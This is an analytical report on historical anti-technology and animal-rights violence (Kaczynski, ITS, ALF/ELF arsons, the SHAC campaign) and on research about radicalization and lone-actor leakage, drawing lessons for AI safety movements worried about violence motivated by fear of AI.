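AI safety groups could easily end up in ETC's position, because they ask for a pause, they argue partly from a scenario nobody has observed, and a violent stranger can quote them. Xoconostle's worry was reasonable, but so was Ribeiro's reply that ETC had condemned the attacks and was raising real questions about regulation. Neither could show what the bombers had read or what had persuaded them.

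#### Killings the group claimed

A list of ITS attacks is unreliable if it rests on the group's own statements. Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnology researcher, was shot dead in November 2011. His university's president called him a victim of the country's "climate of violence and social erosion", according to Justice in Mexico's *UNAM Professors Killed*. Business Insider India's *Mexican Anarchists Are Blowing Up Scientists And The Government Is Freaked* (2013) reported that ITS did not claim the killing until 2013. Mexican authorities reportedly attributed it to an ordinary criminal gang. Lubrano nonetheless says ITS killed a nanotechnology scientist in 2011, apparently meaning Méndez Salinas.

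In 2016, ITS claimed responsibility for the deaths of two more people, a chemistry administrator at Mexico's largest university and a computer science student whose shooting had been taken for an armed robbery, according to VICE News. Investigators reportedly found that the administrator had died in an argument with a coworker. In 2017, the group said it had killed another student, whose boyfriend had come under suspicion.

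Lubrano's figure of 48 attacks is therefore best read as the number that ITS claimed. In a country with tens of thousands of killings, ITS could make itself look far more dangerous than it was by writing to journalists to take credit for killings it had not committed.

### The shooting of Roberto Adinolfi

On May 7, 2012, attackers in Genoa, Italy, shot Roberto Adinolfi, a nuclear engineering executive, in the leg. A cell of the Informal Anarchist Federation, a loose network responsible for bombings, claimed the attack, according to Physics Today's *Scientists under attack by eco-anarchist groups* (2012).

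Adinolfi worked for a subsidiary of the industrial conglomerate Finmeccanica. The cell's letter, which Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *So the anarchists are killing scientists now…* (2012) quotes, said little about him. It said that Finmeccanica "means bio- and nanotechnology" and stood for new frontiers of Italian capitalism. So the cell shot a nuclear engineer partly over technologies outside his own field, because he was a senior person at a company it hated. (The blog's title is wrong about this attack, since Adinolfi survived.)

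The cell also wrote that it was uniting with eco-anarchists in Mexico, Chile, Greece and the United Kingdom. Such a claim is easy to make and doesn't establish that anyone abroad helped. But it suggests that these groups were reading each other's statements, which may be enough for one group to imitate another.

### Kaczynski's readers

Kaczynski had more followers while he was in prison than when he lived in Montana. By his own account, he had people willing and able to do substantial research for him only from 2011. His followers did not agree with each other. HSToday reports that Anders Breivik, the far-right extremist who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, copied passages from Kaczynski's manifesto into his own. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) reports that the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 also quoted Kaczynski.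 Luigi Mangione reportedly gave the manifesto four stars on a book review site. In April 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome who, Lubrano writes, was allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski and ran an Instagram account with over 200,000 followers.

Fleming, quoted in UnHerd, compares Kaczynski to Nietzsche because Kaczynski is so hard to classify that radicals of every kind can find something in him. They have had to ignore much of what he said. Kaczynski repudiated ITS in 2012. He called nationalism a goal for fools, and in a 2020 essay he attacked ecofascism, which combines environmentalism with racial supremacy. He also came to regret calling himself an anarchist.

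None of this shows that the manifesto made anyone violent. A man who has already decided to kill immigrants may quote Kaczynski because people in the forums he uses admire him. The case that Kaczynski influenced ITS is stronger, because the group adopted his opposition to technology and his choice of victims as well as his prose.

### How these beliefs differ from fear of AI extinction

Fleming has a good test for whether someone is hostile to technology itself or opposes it for another reason. He asks what change of belief would lead the person to accept it. A radical environmentalist might welcome new technology if it could stop climate change and save the wilderness. Kaczynski admitted that rational planning might one day solve environmental problems, but he would still have opposed the technology because he thought such planning itself threatened freedom.

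Most people who fear extinction from AI would drop their main objection to building a superintelligence if somebody showed how to align one, and many would be delighted by the medicine it could produce. Kaczynski would have considered an AI that reliably met every human need close to the worst possible outcome, because it would leave people with nothing to struggle for.

Kaczynski wrote in 2009 that he would prefer a world with a thousandth of its population, which today would mean about eight million people. He expected the population to fall once industry was gone. ITS went further and declared war on the human race. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence because it might kill eight billion people has roughly the opposite aim.

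Opposition to technology in general can overlap with the fear that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2018 letter Kaczynski urged people to get rid of the technological system "before it gets rid of us", and a frightened reader could take that for a warning about AI. A person who despaired of regulating AI could also conclude that only the collapse of industry would stop it, and so adopt Kaczynski's program for a different reason.

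Kaczynski saw other movements as places to recruit. In his 2016 book, he told followers that they could work inside radical environmentalist groups to win people over, or even take over a group, as long as they remembered that their only purpose was to fight technology. Protest groups concerned with AI therefore have reason to learn to distinguish new members who want to stop one technology from those who want to get rid of the power grid.

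### Which lessons carry over

The closest parallel between these earlier attacks and violence over AI is the choice of victims. Kaczynski, ITS and the Genoa cell all attacked people because of the positions they held, and the document attributed to Moreno-Gama lists people on the same basis. Security for only a famous chief executive would not have protected most of the earlier victims, who included guards and a colleague who opened someone else's parcel.

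Commentators will probably also blame their political opponents for violence motivated by fear of AI. When Kaczynski's manifesto appeared in 1995, conservative commentators used it against environmentalists, and the broadcaster Tony Snow compared it to a book by Vice President Al Gore. A few months earlier, parts of the left had blamed Republicans for the Oklahoma City bombing. Scholars still disagree about how close Kaczynski was to the environmental movement. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to rouse like-minded environmental extremists. Fleming disagrees and has the better evidence, because the archive shows that Kaczynski had not heard of Earth First! until about 1987, by which time he had been sending bombs for nearly a decade.

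AI safety advocates can use only part of that defense. They can truthfully say that they reject violence, but Sam Kirchner came out of their movement, and the document attributed to Moreno-Gama describes the same danger they do.

These attackers differ most in motive from people who fear that AI will cause extinction. Kaczynski wrote in 1971 that he did not expect to accomplish anything by his revenge, and ITS later said it did not believe in a better tomorrow. Evidence that bombs fail to stop research matters little to such attackers. Someone who wants to prevent extinction needs the violence to work, so Ribeiro's complaint that the bombs were helping nanotechnology ought to trouble them. The campaigns against animal experiments and genetically modified crops are a closer precedent than the Unabomber for people who want to end one practice and leave the rest of modern life alone.

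## Attacks on animal researchers and arson against biotechnology laboratories

For decades, underground activists in Britain and the United States broke into laboratories, burned buildings and threatened scientists in order to end experiments on animals. From the late 1990s, a related group of environmentalists set fire to university offices they associated with genetically modified plants. Millions of people shared some of these concerns and acted on them lawfully, by joining charities, changing what they bought or lobbying for new rules.

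The attackers drove a few scientists out of their line of work and cost universities millions of dollars, but they did not stop animal research or plant genetics.

### The rule against harming life

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) began in Britain in 1976. It has no leaders or membership list. Anyone who frees animals, or damages the property of people who use them, can claim the act for the ALF if they follow its guidelines, which include taking every precaution against harming people or animals. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) adopted the same structure and a similar rule in the 1990s. Its aims were wider, and HSToday says it wanted to end modern civilization. But its followers chose which laboratories to burn because they opposed genetic engineering.

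FBI agents thought the ELF took the rule seriously. HeraldNet's *ELF says it set fire to UW plant center* reports that they suspected the group waited to claim its fires until it knew nobody was hurt.

The Animal Rights Militia and the Justice Department (an underground group, not the government agency) rejected the rule and endorsed violence against people, though HSToday connects neither to any death. The ALF also couldn't enforce the rule on people who used its name, because it had no members to expel. Stop AI, by contrast, could expel Sam Kirchner and warn the police about him.

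### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 British television showed undercover footage of its staff hitting beagles. Activists then founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which aimed to put the company out of business.

SHAC targeted the businesses that Huntingdon relied on, including its banks, insurers, customers and shareholders. Huntingdon could not give up animal testing without closing down, but a bank had thousands of other clients, and dropping Huntingdon was the easiest way to end the harassment. *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, 2010) describes how activists in the United States harassed employees of the investment firm Stephens Inc., which then sold its Huntingdon stock. The tactic could work against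 AI companies too, since a firm that insures or builds data centers usually has other customers.

Much of the campaign by Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) against Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, was legal. But in February 2001, masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home. SHAC's American organizers ran websites that published employees' home addresses and celebrated attacks on them. In March 2006 a New Jersey jury convicted six of these organizers under the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992. In 2009 a British court sentenced seven SHAC activists to up to 11 years in prison for conspiring to blackmail companies that dealt with Huntingdon. SHAC shut down in 2014, while Huntingdon was still operating.

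### Attacks on University of California researchers

Dario Ringach, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), experimented on macaque monkeys to study how the brain processes vision. Activists protested at his home and gave his neighbors leaflets about his work. In August 2006 he sent the ALF an email titled "You win", in which he promised to stop the experiments. A university spokeswoman confirmed that he had sent it (Daily Bruin, *Researcher vows to stop using animals*, 2006). The ALF said he had asked it to take his name off websites and leave his family alone (UPI, 2006).

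Two months earlier, activists using the ALF's name had mistakenly left a firebomb meant for his colleague Lynn Fairbanks on the porch of her elderly neighbor. It did not go off. Leaving a firebomb at an occupied house, let alone the wrong one, is hard to reconcile with a claim to have taken every precaution against harming people.

Giving in may not have ended the campaign against Ringach. A personal blog, *Primate researcher quits after colleague is target of firebomb* (2006), reported that the Primate Freedom Project would keep targeting him until he recorded a video apology. Attacks on other researchers continued. In 2007 activists left a device under the car of Arthur Rosenbaum, a UCLA eye surgeon, and in 2008 another device damaged the front door of Edythe London, who studied addiction. That August a firebomb at the Santa Cruz home of the biologist David Feldheim forced him to escape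 with his wife and children from an upper floor. In March 2009 activists burned the car of David Jentsch, a UCLA neuroscientist. Ringach's surrender may have encouraged these attacks, but the attempt on Fairbanks came before it, so activists were already willing to use violence.

### The fires at Michigan State and the University of Washington

On New Year's Eve 1999, Marie Mason and her then-husband, Frank Ambrose, set fire to offices in Michigan State University's Agriculture Hall on behalf of the ELF. The offices belonged to a project that developed genetically modified crops for poor countries. Researchers at the university had received about $20 million from the US foreign aid agency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Michigan State University Eco-Terrorist Gets 21 Years and 10 Months* (2009). The fire injured nobody and did about $1 million in damage. Repairs took about a year,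 but the project's director, Catherine Ives, told The State News that her program was running again in four to six weeks (*Group takes credit for second research arson*, 2001).

On May 21, 2001, an ELF cell burned down Merrill Hall, part of the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle. Its target was Toby Bradshaw, who studied the genetics of poplar trees. The ELF called him a "driving force" in genetic tree research and said his work released mutant genes into forests. Activists had tried to sabotage his research during the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization, when they cut down some raspberry canes.

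The arsonists carried some pet snakes to safety before they lit the fire. Bradshaw lost lecture notes and slides, but his trees were in a nearby greenhouse and his data were on backup tapes, so he expected to be working again within a couple of weeks. His colleagues lost much more. Sarah Reichard was growing 100 showy stickseed plants in her laboratory, about a quarter of all those in existence, and other researchers in the building worked on restoring prairies and wetlands. Valerie Easton, who ran the center's library, recalled in Crosscut's *ELF members gained nothing by the UW arson* (2008) that rebuilding took three years and that she left her job because of how administrators handled the aftermath.

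#### Whether Bradshaw was engineering trees

Bradshaw was doing very little of the genetic engineering that the arsonists supposed. A University of Washington fact sheet says his group had bred about 15,000 poplar seedlings at the center since 1995 by ordinary cross-pollination. The group also had 80 genetically engineered poplars, obtained from Oregon State University the previous autumn. Each contained one added gene from another poplar, and none ever left the laboratory. Nobody at the center was inserting genes into trees, though Bradshaw said his group might eventually do so.

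Bradshaw later co-wrote an article for the Genetic Literacy Project that says his work "did not involve genetically engineered trees", which overlooks those 80 plants. Still, the ELF was wrong to accuse him of releasing mutant genes. At the time of the fire, he was helping to organize a conference on the safety of engineered trees and had invited environmental groups.

The same night, ELF members set fires at a poplar nursery in Oregon. Its managers told Grist that they grew no engineered trees, although a university genetics group had once owned the land.

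According to an FBI agent who briefed the center's staff, the attackers had scouted the site at least twice and communicated in code. Despite this careful planning, they were still mistaken about the science. Someone who attacked an AI company could easily make a similar mistake, because the people trying to make its systems safe often work in the same building as those making them more powerful.

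### Counting attacks, damage and deaths

Published totals range from 189 attacks to 5,578, mainly because their compilers counted different acts in different places. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) included only arsons and bombings by supporters of the ALF or ELF. It also cites a doctoral dissertation by Young that counted other crimes. Carson collected every crime she could find by radical environmental and animal rights groups in the United States. *Ecoterrorism* (2014), by the political scientists Sivan Hirsch-Hoefler and Cas Mudde in Good Authority, counted animal rights crimes worldwide using a magazine to which activists report their own actions. The FBI published its own totals, one of them in *When Talk Turns to Terror* (2005).

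| Source | Place and period | Acts counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSToday | More than three decades | ALF and ELF vandalism and arson | Over 189 |
| Chermak and colleagues | United States, 1995–2010 | ALF and ELF arsons and bombings | 239 |
| FBI testimony | United States, 1996 to early 2002 | ALF and ELF crimes | Over 600 |
| Carson | United States, 1970–2007 | Environmental and animal rights crimes | 1,056 |
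| FBI | United States, 15 years to 2005 | Environmental and animal rights crimes | 1,200 |
| Young | United States, 1993–2003 | Environmental and animal rights crimes | Over 1,400 |
| Good Authority | Worldwide, 2003–2010 | Animal rights crimes | 5,578 |

Definitions do not explain every difference between the counts. HSToday's figure must be too low, since Chermak and colleagues found more arsons and bombings alone in a period half as long. Young found more crimes in 11 years than Carson did in 38, so Carson's list is probably missing many minor crimes. Two thirds of the worldwide total was vandalism, which newspapers often ignore.

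The share of these crimes that counts as terrorism depends even more on definitions. Carson classified 622 of her 1,056 incidents, or 59%, as terrorist. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde put the share below 10%, because they count an act as terrorism only if it makes people fear for their physical safety. By their definition, burning an empty truck at night, far from any home, is not terrorism. *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012) even calls the attacks "almost universally nonviolent", which is true only if violence means force against people.

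The FBI told Congress in 2002 that the ALF and ELF had caused more than $43 million in damage since 1996. A single fire at a Colorado ski resort accounted for $12 million of that. Estimates for the Seattle fire vary. University of Washington Magazine's *Arsonists destroy Merrill Hall in $4.1 million blaze* puts the damage at $4.1 million, while the university asked the state for $5.4 million to rebuild and repair. Later accounts give $6 million or $7 million. Some of these figures are probably the value of what the fire destroyed, and others the cost of replacing it.

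No source establishes that these movements killed anyone in the United States. Chermak and colleagues found no deaths in the 239 attacks they studied. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde cite a dataset with three "assassinations", but such databases usually classify attacks by the attacker's intent, so these three may not have killed anyone. Carson lists one suspected killing, that of Hyram Kitchen, dean of a Tennessee veterinary school, in 1990. Someone had reportedly threatened to kill one dean a month for a year. But WBIR, a local television station, reports that the case is unsolved and that the theory of an animal rights motive "never panned out".

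Attacks of this kind have injured people in the United States. In 1987, George Alexander, a California mill worker, nearly died when his saw struck a metal spike in a tree. An archived report by the ADL, which monitors extremism, says that nobody had been injured in such an American attack, presumably because the ADL left out tree-spiking or had doubts about who was responsible.

### Who carried out the attacks

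Chermak and colleagues identified 59 people convicted of ALF and ELF arsons and bombings. Seven of them accounted for 65 of the group's 147 offenses. Small, informal groups of people who knew one another committed most of the offenses, and lone actors committed only about 5%. Theodore Kaczynski, by contrast, acted alone, and prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama did too.

The convicted arsonists had little visible connection to lawful activism. Chermak and colleagues found evidence for only 6% of the offenses that the offenders had previously taken part in the movement's protests. The true share may be higher, because newspapers and court files rarely record who attended a demonstration. But the figure is a reason to doubt that the arsonists were mainly experienced protesters who had lost patience.

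According to the FBI's briefing in Seattle, only a couple of members of the cell that burned Merrill Hall were passionately opposed to genetic engineering, and the rest went along with them.

Carson interviewed 25 lawful activists from a large northeastern city. Most said that violence was wrong or would discredit their cause, and many worried that an arrest would hurt their careers. A few admired people who broke the law, and one would "almost commend" them for standing up for their beliefs. The opinion pyramid would predict this kind of sympathy, and these sympathizers had no plans to join in.

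### Why the attacks declined

Carson's count of American incidents peaked at 159 in 2001 and had fallen to 28 by 2006. Commentators credit new laws, arrests, informants and the change in public mood after September 11, 2001. Given their dates, some of these cannot explain most of the decline.

#### The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act

The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act became law on November 27, 2006, after nearly all the decline had happened. In 2007 the total rose by one, and incidents motivated only by animal rights, which the Act was meant to prevent, rose from 13 to 17.

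Carson's statistical results are mixed. She found no significant change in the number of incidents per month or per quarter after the Act. She then used a series hazard model, which uses the time between incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will happen at a given moment. That chance was 45% lower after the Act. Her later article, *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups* (Carson, 2014), reports a 47% reduction.

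The dissertation's model allowed only for a steady long-term trend, but incidents rose until 2001 and then fell steeply. Its estimate of the Act's effect may therefore include part of a drop that came earlier. The results for the 1992 Act were also inconsistent. The dissertation linked that law to a 60% lower chance of another terrorist attack, but the 2014 article found no significant effect.

#### Arrests and informants

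Arrests fit the timing of the decline better. In December 2005, federal agents arrested six people in five states over arsons in the Northwest (Meyer, 2005, *Biggest-ever Ecoterrorism Bust*). The arrests were part of Operation Backfire, the FBI's investigation of the Family, an ALF and ELF cell responsible for more than 20 attacks. Three months later, the jury in New Jersey convicted the SHAC organizers. Arsons and bombings fell sharply in 2006, and in Carson's data, incidents motivated only by animal rights fell from 45 in 2005 to 13 in 2006.

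However, the charges in December 2005 concerned crimes committed between 1998 and 2001. If the Family had stopped before the arrests, the arrests can't be the reason. They could still have deterred other people or kept members of the Family from starting again. *A Comprehensive Application of Rational Choice Theory* (Carson, Dugan and Yang, 2019) found that incidents declined when federal action made the consequences worse for those who committed them. It also cites earlier studies that found most government measures displaced attacks or provoked more.

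Informants were important because the cells were small and their members trusted each other. Ambrose began working for the FBI in August 2007 and crossed state lines to record conversations with other suspects, according to The State News' *Man charged in 1999 arson sentenced to 9 years in prison* (2008). He helped convict Mason, by then his former wife, who was sentenced to almost 22 years. He was sentenced to nine, which a court later reduced by about three. Two members of the Seattle cell also cooperated with prosecutors. Police made an arrest in only about a third of the attacks that Chermak and colleagues studied, but because a few people committed many of them, one good informant could help solve several fires. However, Ambrose became an informant after the number of attacks had fallen.

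#### Changes within the movement and among scientists

HSToday attributes the decline in this violence to the September 11 attacks and the crackdown that followed. The timing fits, since 2001 was the peak year, but no study separates the effect of tougher policing from the possibility that activists had become less willing to do anything that looked like terrorism.

Some evidence suggests that a movement can be shocked by its own violence. After Alexander's injury, the Earth First! organizer Judi Bari backed away from tree-spiking and worked with loggers. Carson's dissertation found no resulting fall in attacks, but a 2016 study she co-wrote found one.

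Scientists also became more willing to defend animal research in public. Ringach's department published a letter in the Daily Bruin, *Discuss, don't threaten, research* (2006), supporting him and explaining that his work might help to develop visual prostheses. The same year, a British teenager, Laurie Pycroft, founded Pro-Test to support a new animal laboratory at Oxford. Jentsch started a Los Angeles branch after the attack on his car, and hundreds of people joined its first rally. This public support may have made individual researchers feel less alone. Nobody has shown that it reduced attacks, and in the United States it mostly came after the steepest fall in attacks.

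The evidence for Britain is weaker. A 2005 law made it a crime to harm animal research by threatening its suppliers, and long prison sentences removed the SHAC leaders who ran the main campaign. These measures targeted the right tactic, but without reliable yearly figures it is hard to say how much they achieved.

### Civil-liberties criticism

The 1992 law punished people who caused more than $10,000 in damage to an "animal enterprise", such as a laboratory or farm, according to *Homeland Insecurities*. The 2006 Act extended protection to people and companies connected with such an enterprise, so it covered SHAC's main tactic of targeting them. It also criminalized putting someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury through threats, vandalism or harassment. The Act exempts peaceful protest protected by the Constitution.

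Critics worried that prosecutors would use the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act against protesters, and its first major test gave them some support. In 2009 the government charged four people over protests at the homes of University of California researchers. A federal judge dismissed the indictment in 2010 because it did not specify what crimes they had allegedly committed.

A second criticism is that officials have applied the word "terrorism" inconsistently. In 2004 a senior FBI official called animal rights extremism and ecoterrorism the bureau's highest domestic terrorism priority, although these movements had no confirmed killings in the United States. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde point out that officials hardly ever described the radical anti-abortion movement as terrorist, even though some of its members committed terrorism. They would apply the label to particular acts and groups rather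 than to a whole movement. CounterVortex, a left-wing website, contrasted the FBI's treatment of Mason's fire, which hurt nobody, with its handling of four men who had carried out racist assaults.

Judge Paul Maloney defended Mason's sentence by saying "we can't let ideas and dialogue be beat by fear and intimidation". That is a good reason to punish arson against researchers more severely than arson for insurance money. It doesn't justify treating people who share the arsonist's opinions as suspects. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde are right to judge each act separately.

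### What the attacks achieved

Threats against individual scientists were more effective than arson. Ringach gave up primate research, and in 2015 Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist in Tübingen, Germany, also decided to stop working with monkeys after a campaign that included threats. More than 2,000 scientists signed a statement of support within 48 hours, according to Science 2.0's *Militant animal rights activists have won a battle against science*, but he did not change his mind. The Society for Neuroscience complained in *SfN Submits Letter to the Editor to Science* (2015) that extremists had once again silenced important research.

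These victories did not come close to stopping animal research or the planting of genetically modified crops. Ringach later published research on the visual cortex of mice, and many of his colleagues continued their animal experiments. In Britain, where the campaign was fiercest, the number of scientific procedures on animals rose from about 2.6 million in 2001 to about 4.1 million in 2013, according to government statistics. Worldwide, farmers planted more than three times as much land with genetically modified crops in 2010 as in 2000. Both activities might have grown faster without the attacks.

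An animal rights activist who frightens one scientist into quitting has spared some monkeys, and can count that as a success even if every other laboratory stays open. But frightening one AI researcher into quitting does almost nothing to prevent extinction, because another researcher or company can still build superintelligence.

Lawful pressure can also close a laboratory. In May 2026, a university's animal care committee suspended a neuroscientist's experiments on monkeys, citing the laboratory's record of surgical problems. Federal inspectors had visited, and an implant had come loose from one animal's skull. The animal rights group PETA, which had campaigned against the laboratory, gives this account in *After Years of Cutting Into Monkeys' Skulls, This Experimenter's Program Has Collapsed*.

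## How people come to commit political violence

Most people who think their cause justifies violence never commit any. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz et al., 2021) estimates that fewer than 1% do. Some people who commit violence cared little about the cause beforehand, like the members of the Seattle arson cell who reportedly went along with the others. The best-known models of how people become violent differ mainly in how well they account for these two facts.

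### Moghaddam's staircase

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared the path to terrorism to a staircase that narrows as it rises and must be climbed one floor at a time. The ground floor holds the many people who feel that society treats them or their group unfairly. Some of them climb to the first floor to look for ways to improve their situation. Those who find none move to the second, where they grow angry at whoever they blame. Those who keep climbing come to see terrorism as morally right on the third floor and join a terrorist group on the fourth. On the fifth they learn to see enemy civilians as less than human, and so as legitimate targets.

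Attackers often don't go through the stages in the order the staircase model describes. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that friends and relatives were central to how they got involved. Some people adopted the ideology only after joining a militant group. This complicates the remedy the model suggests, which is to give people in the early stages lawful ways to get what they want.

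McCauley and Moskalenko, who review this work, make the more basic objection that the staircase model treats the move from approving of terrorism to taking part in it as just another step, when hardly anyone makes that move. The model also doesn't account for lone actors, people who plan and carry out an attack without direction from a group, because they never reach the fourth floor.

### The pyramids of opinion and action

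McCauley and Moskalenko's two separate pyramids classify people but do not explain why anyone moves up. To explain that, they list mechanisms drawn from case histories, several of which require no ideology. A person may take part because a friend or lover already has, or because violence offers status and excitement. Small illegal favors for a group can lead to larger ones. Losing a job, a home or a loved one can strengthen any of these mechanisms by leaving a person open to new people and ideas, which McCauley and Moskalenko call unfreezing.

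The list is plausible but so long that some item on it will fit almost anyone. Wolfowicz and colleagues point out that the model does not explain why only some people with radical opinions act on them.

Lone actors are also hard to explain, because they have no comrades to draw them in and their opinions seem to lead straight to action. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest there are two types. "Disconnected-disordered" attackers are loners with a grievance, mental health problems and some experience with weapons, and resemble school shooters. Theodore Kaczynski is the main example. "Caring-compelled" attackers have normal social lives but feel so much sympathy for victims of an injustice that they think they must act. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action while holding his stillborn granddaughter. McCauley and Moskalenko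 admit that people like Waagner challenge their model, since strong emotion apparently turned his opinion into action without any help from a group.

### Needs, narratives and networks

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski's 3N model explains political violence through a need, a narrative and a network. The need is to matter and to have other people's respect. Everyone has this need, but humiliation, failure or rejection can make it urgent. The narrative identifies an enemy and presents violence against it as a noble way to regain significance. The network is a group of people who believe the narrative, make it seem true and honor those who act on it.

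*Radicalization Leading to Violence* (Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues, 2019) found that, among 470 Canadians, those who felt more detached from Canadian society were more supportive of political violence, and those who supported it were more interested in joining a radical group. The same pattern appeared in Pakistan and Spain. A further experiment varied how alienated American participants felt, and found that alienation increased support for violence, partly by making violence easier to justify morally.

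Participants in these studies did not have to join anything. One of the two questions about joining asked whether they would support a group that defies the law to fight for its principles, and a peaceful blockader like Wynd Kaufmyn could honestly say yes to that.

The model's breadth is also a weakness. It treats revenge, anger on behalf of a group and devotion to a leader as forms of one search for significance, so it is hard to think of a motive that would count against it. McCauley and Moskalenko add that officials could more easily look for a specific grievance than for a quest for significance. Ellenberg (2025), in a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, argues that narrative and network cannot be separated in practice, because the narrative that matters is the one a person's network shares.

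### Why opinion and action come apart

Opinions are weak predictors of extreme behavior in general. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts but only 5% ever attempted suicide. Violence for a cause has further obstacles, since most people find it repugnant and have jobs and families to lose.

People with extreme beliefs may also lack the means or opportunity to act on them. Humam al-Balawi praised jihad online for months without taking part in it. He became a suicide bomber and attacked a CIA base in Afghanistan only after Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. His opinions were already extreme before then, but he had lacked access to a target.

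People with weak opinions can become involved in political violence through the groups they belong to. *Clandestine Political Violence*, a 2013 book by the sociologist Donatella della Porta, compares left-wing, right-wing, Basque nationalist and jihadist underground groups. Small cells that lost contact with their sympathizers came to care more about protecting and avenging their members than about their original cause. A person could stay in such a cell out of loyalty alone. According to *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups*, attendance at religious services predicts support for suicide attacks better than personal devotion does, which suggests that belonging matters more than piety.

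Very few researchers have compared violent and nonviolent people who share a cause. In 2010, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslims who held radical views. Both groups distrusted the government, hated Western foreign policy and felt excluded to some degree. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, studied at university and had jobs, and they had a deeper understanding of Islam. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that the people who know and care most about a cause are the most likely to kill for it.

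### Which factors go with violence

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 1,302 estimates, from 127 studies in democratic countries, of how strongly various factors are associated with radical attitudes, willingness to use violence, and radical behavior. Radical behavior meant violent or illegal action for a cause, including terrorism. They expressed each association as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation in an outcome that one factor can account for, so an *r* of 0.30 corresponds to 9%.

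| Factor | Correlation with radical behavior | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Previous imprisonment | 0.63 | 2 |
| Being male | 0.39 | 7 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 | 2 |
| Criminal history | 0.35 | 4 |
| Online contact with extremists | 0.31 | 2 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 | 11 |
| Delinquent or radical friends | 0.30 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 0.19 | 7 |
| Mental health problems | 0.16 | 2 |
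| Education | −0.04 (not significant) | 13 |

The strongest factors also predict ordinary crime. Some of the figures are uncertain, particularly those for imprisonment and job loss, which each come from two estimates. Results for most of the factors also varied widely between studies.

The correlation for radical attitudes qualifies the two-pyramids model a little. Opinion does have something to do with action, even though nearly everyone with radical opinions stays peaceful. The 3N model does less well. Directly measured, the quest for significance had a correlation of only 0.14 with radical attitudes and 0.11 with willingness to use violence.

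Many of these factors overlap. For example, an angry person may also feel discriminated against. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) therefore took the 12 factors that Wolfowicz and colleagues had found most strongly linked to willingness to use violence and tested them against each other. The study surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries, all supporters of a major political party or members of a majority religion.

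Three factors stood out. Moral neutralization (pooled effect 0.49) means having justifications for violence that would otherwise trouble one's conscience. Obsessive passion (0.51) is a commitment to a cause that a person can't give up even when it damages the rest of their life. Perceived discrimination (0.30) is the sense that others treat one's group unfairly. These effects are regression slopes, not correlations, and each measures what a factor adds once the others are taken into account. Knowing which cause a person supported added little.

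Bélanger and colleagues also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral neutralization and obsessive passion were again associated with willingness to use violence, while the effect of perceived discrimination was weak and uncertain.

The result for moral neutralization is less informative than it looks because the two measures partly overlap. Someone who says that violence is acceptable for a good cause will naturally be more willing to say they would use it. The result for obsessive passion is more informative, because the survey also measured a flexible kind of commitment that leaves room for the rest of life, and this had no stable link to violence. But all of these results come from questionnaires answered at a single moment, so they can't show whether the attitudes came before the willingness to use violence, or who would act.

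The evidence on activism is contradictory. In the meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues, people who had done more lawful activism were more willing to use violence (*r* = 0.33). Yet the terrorists whom Bartlett, Birdwell and King studied had protested less than the nonviolent radicals, and few of the convicted animal rights and environmental arsonists had a known history of protest. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that activists are more likely to say they would fight for their cause but less likely to do it, because they already have something to do for it.

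### Lone attackers often tell someone

Lone actors are harder to detect than groups, but other people often know about their beliefs or plans. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. In 79% of cases, other people knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58%, others knew specific details of the preparations. According to a summary of the paper, many, but not all, of the 119 were socially isolated, and no single profile fitted them.

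Researchers use the term "leakage" for an attacker's disclosure of intent to others before an attack. Estimates of how common it is vary, which may be because research teams chose different cases or had different amounts of information about friends and relatives. RUSI (2016), a British defense think tank, found leakage in 46% of lone-actor cases, even counting people who had revealed only their extreme views. It also found that 45% of leakage by religious attackers was to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues studied 55 lone actors and concluded that they are generally bad at keeping their plans secret.

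Mass shooters, most of whom have no political cause, reveal their intentions beforehand about as often as RUSI's lone actors. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* covers 170 attackers in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 had told someone that they meant to do harm, and 35 had mentioned a mass shooting. About two thirds of the 79 had spoken in person, so monitoring social media would have missed most of them, though many of these cases predate social media.

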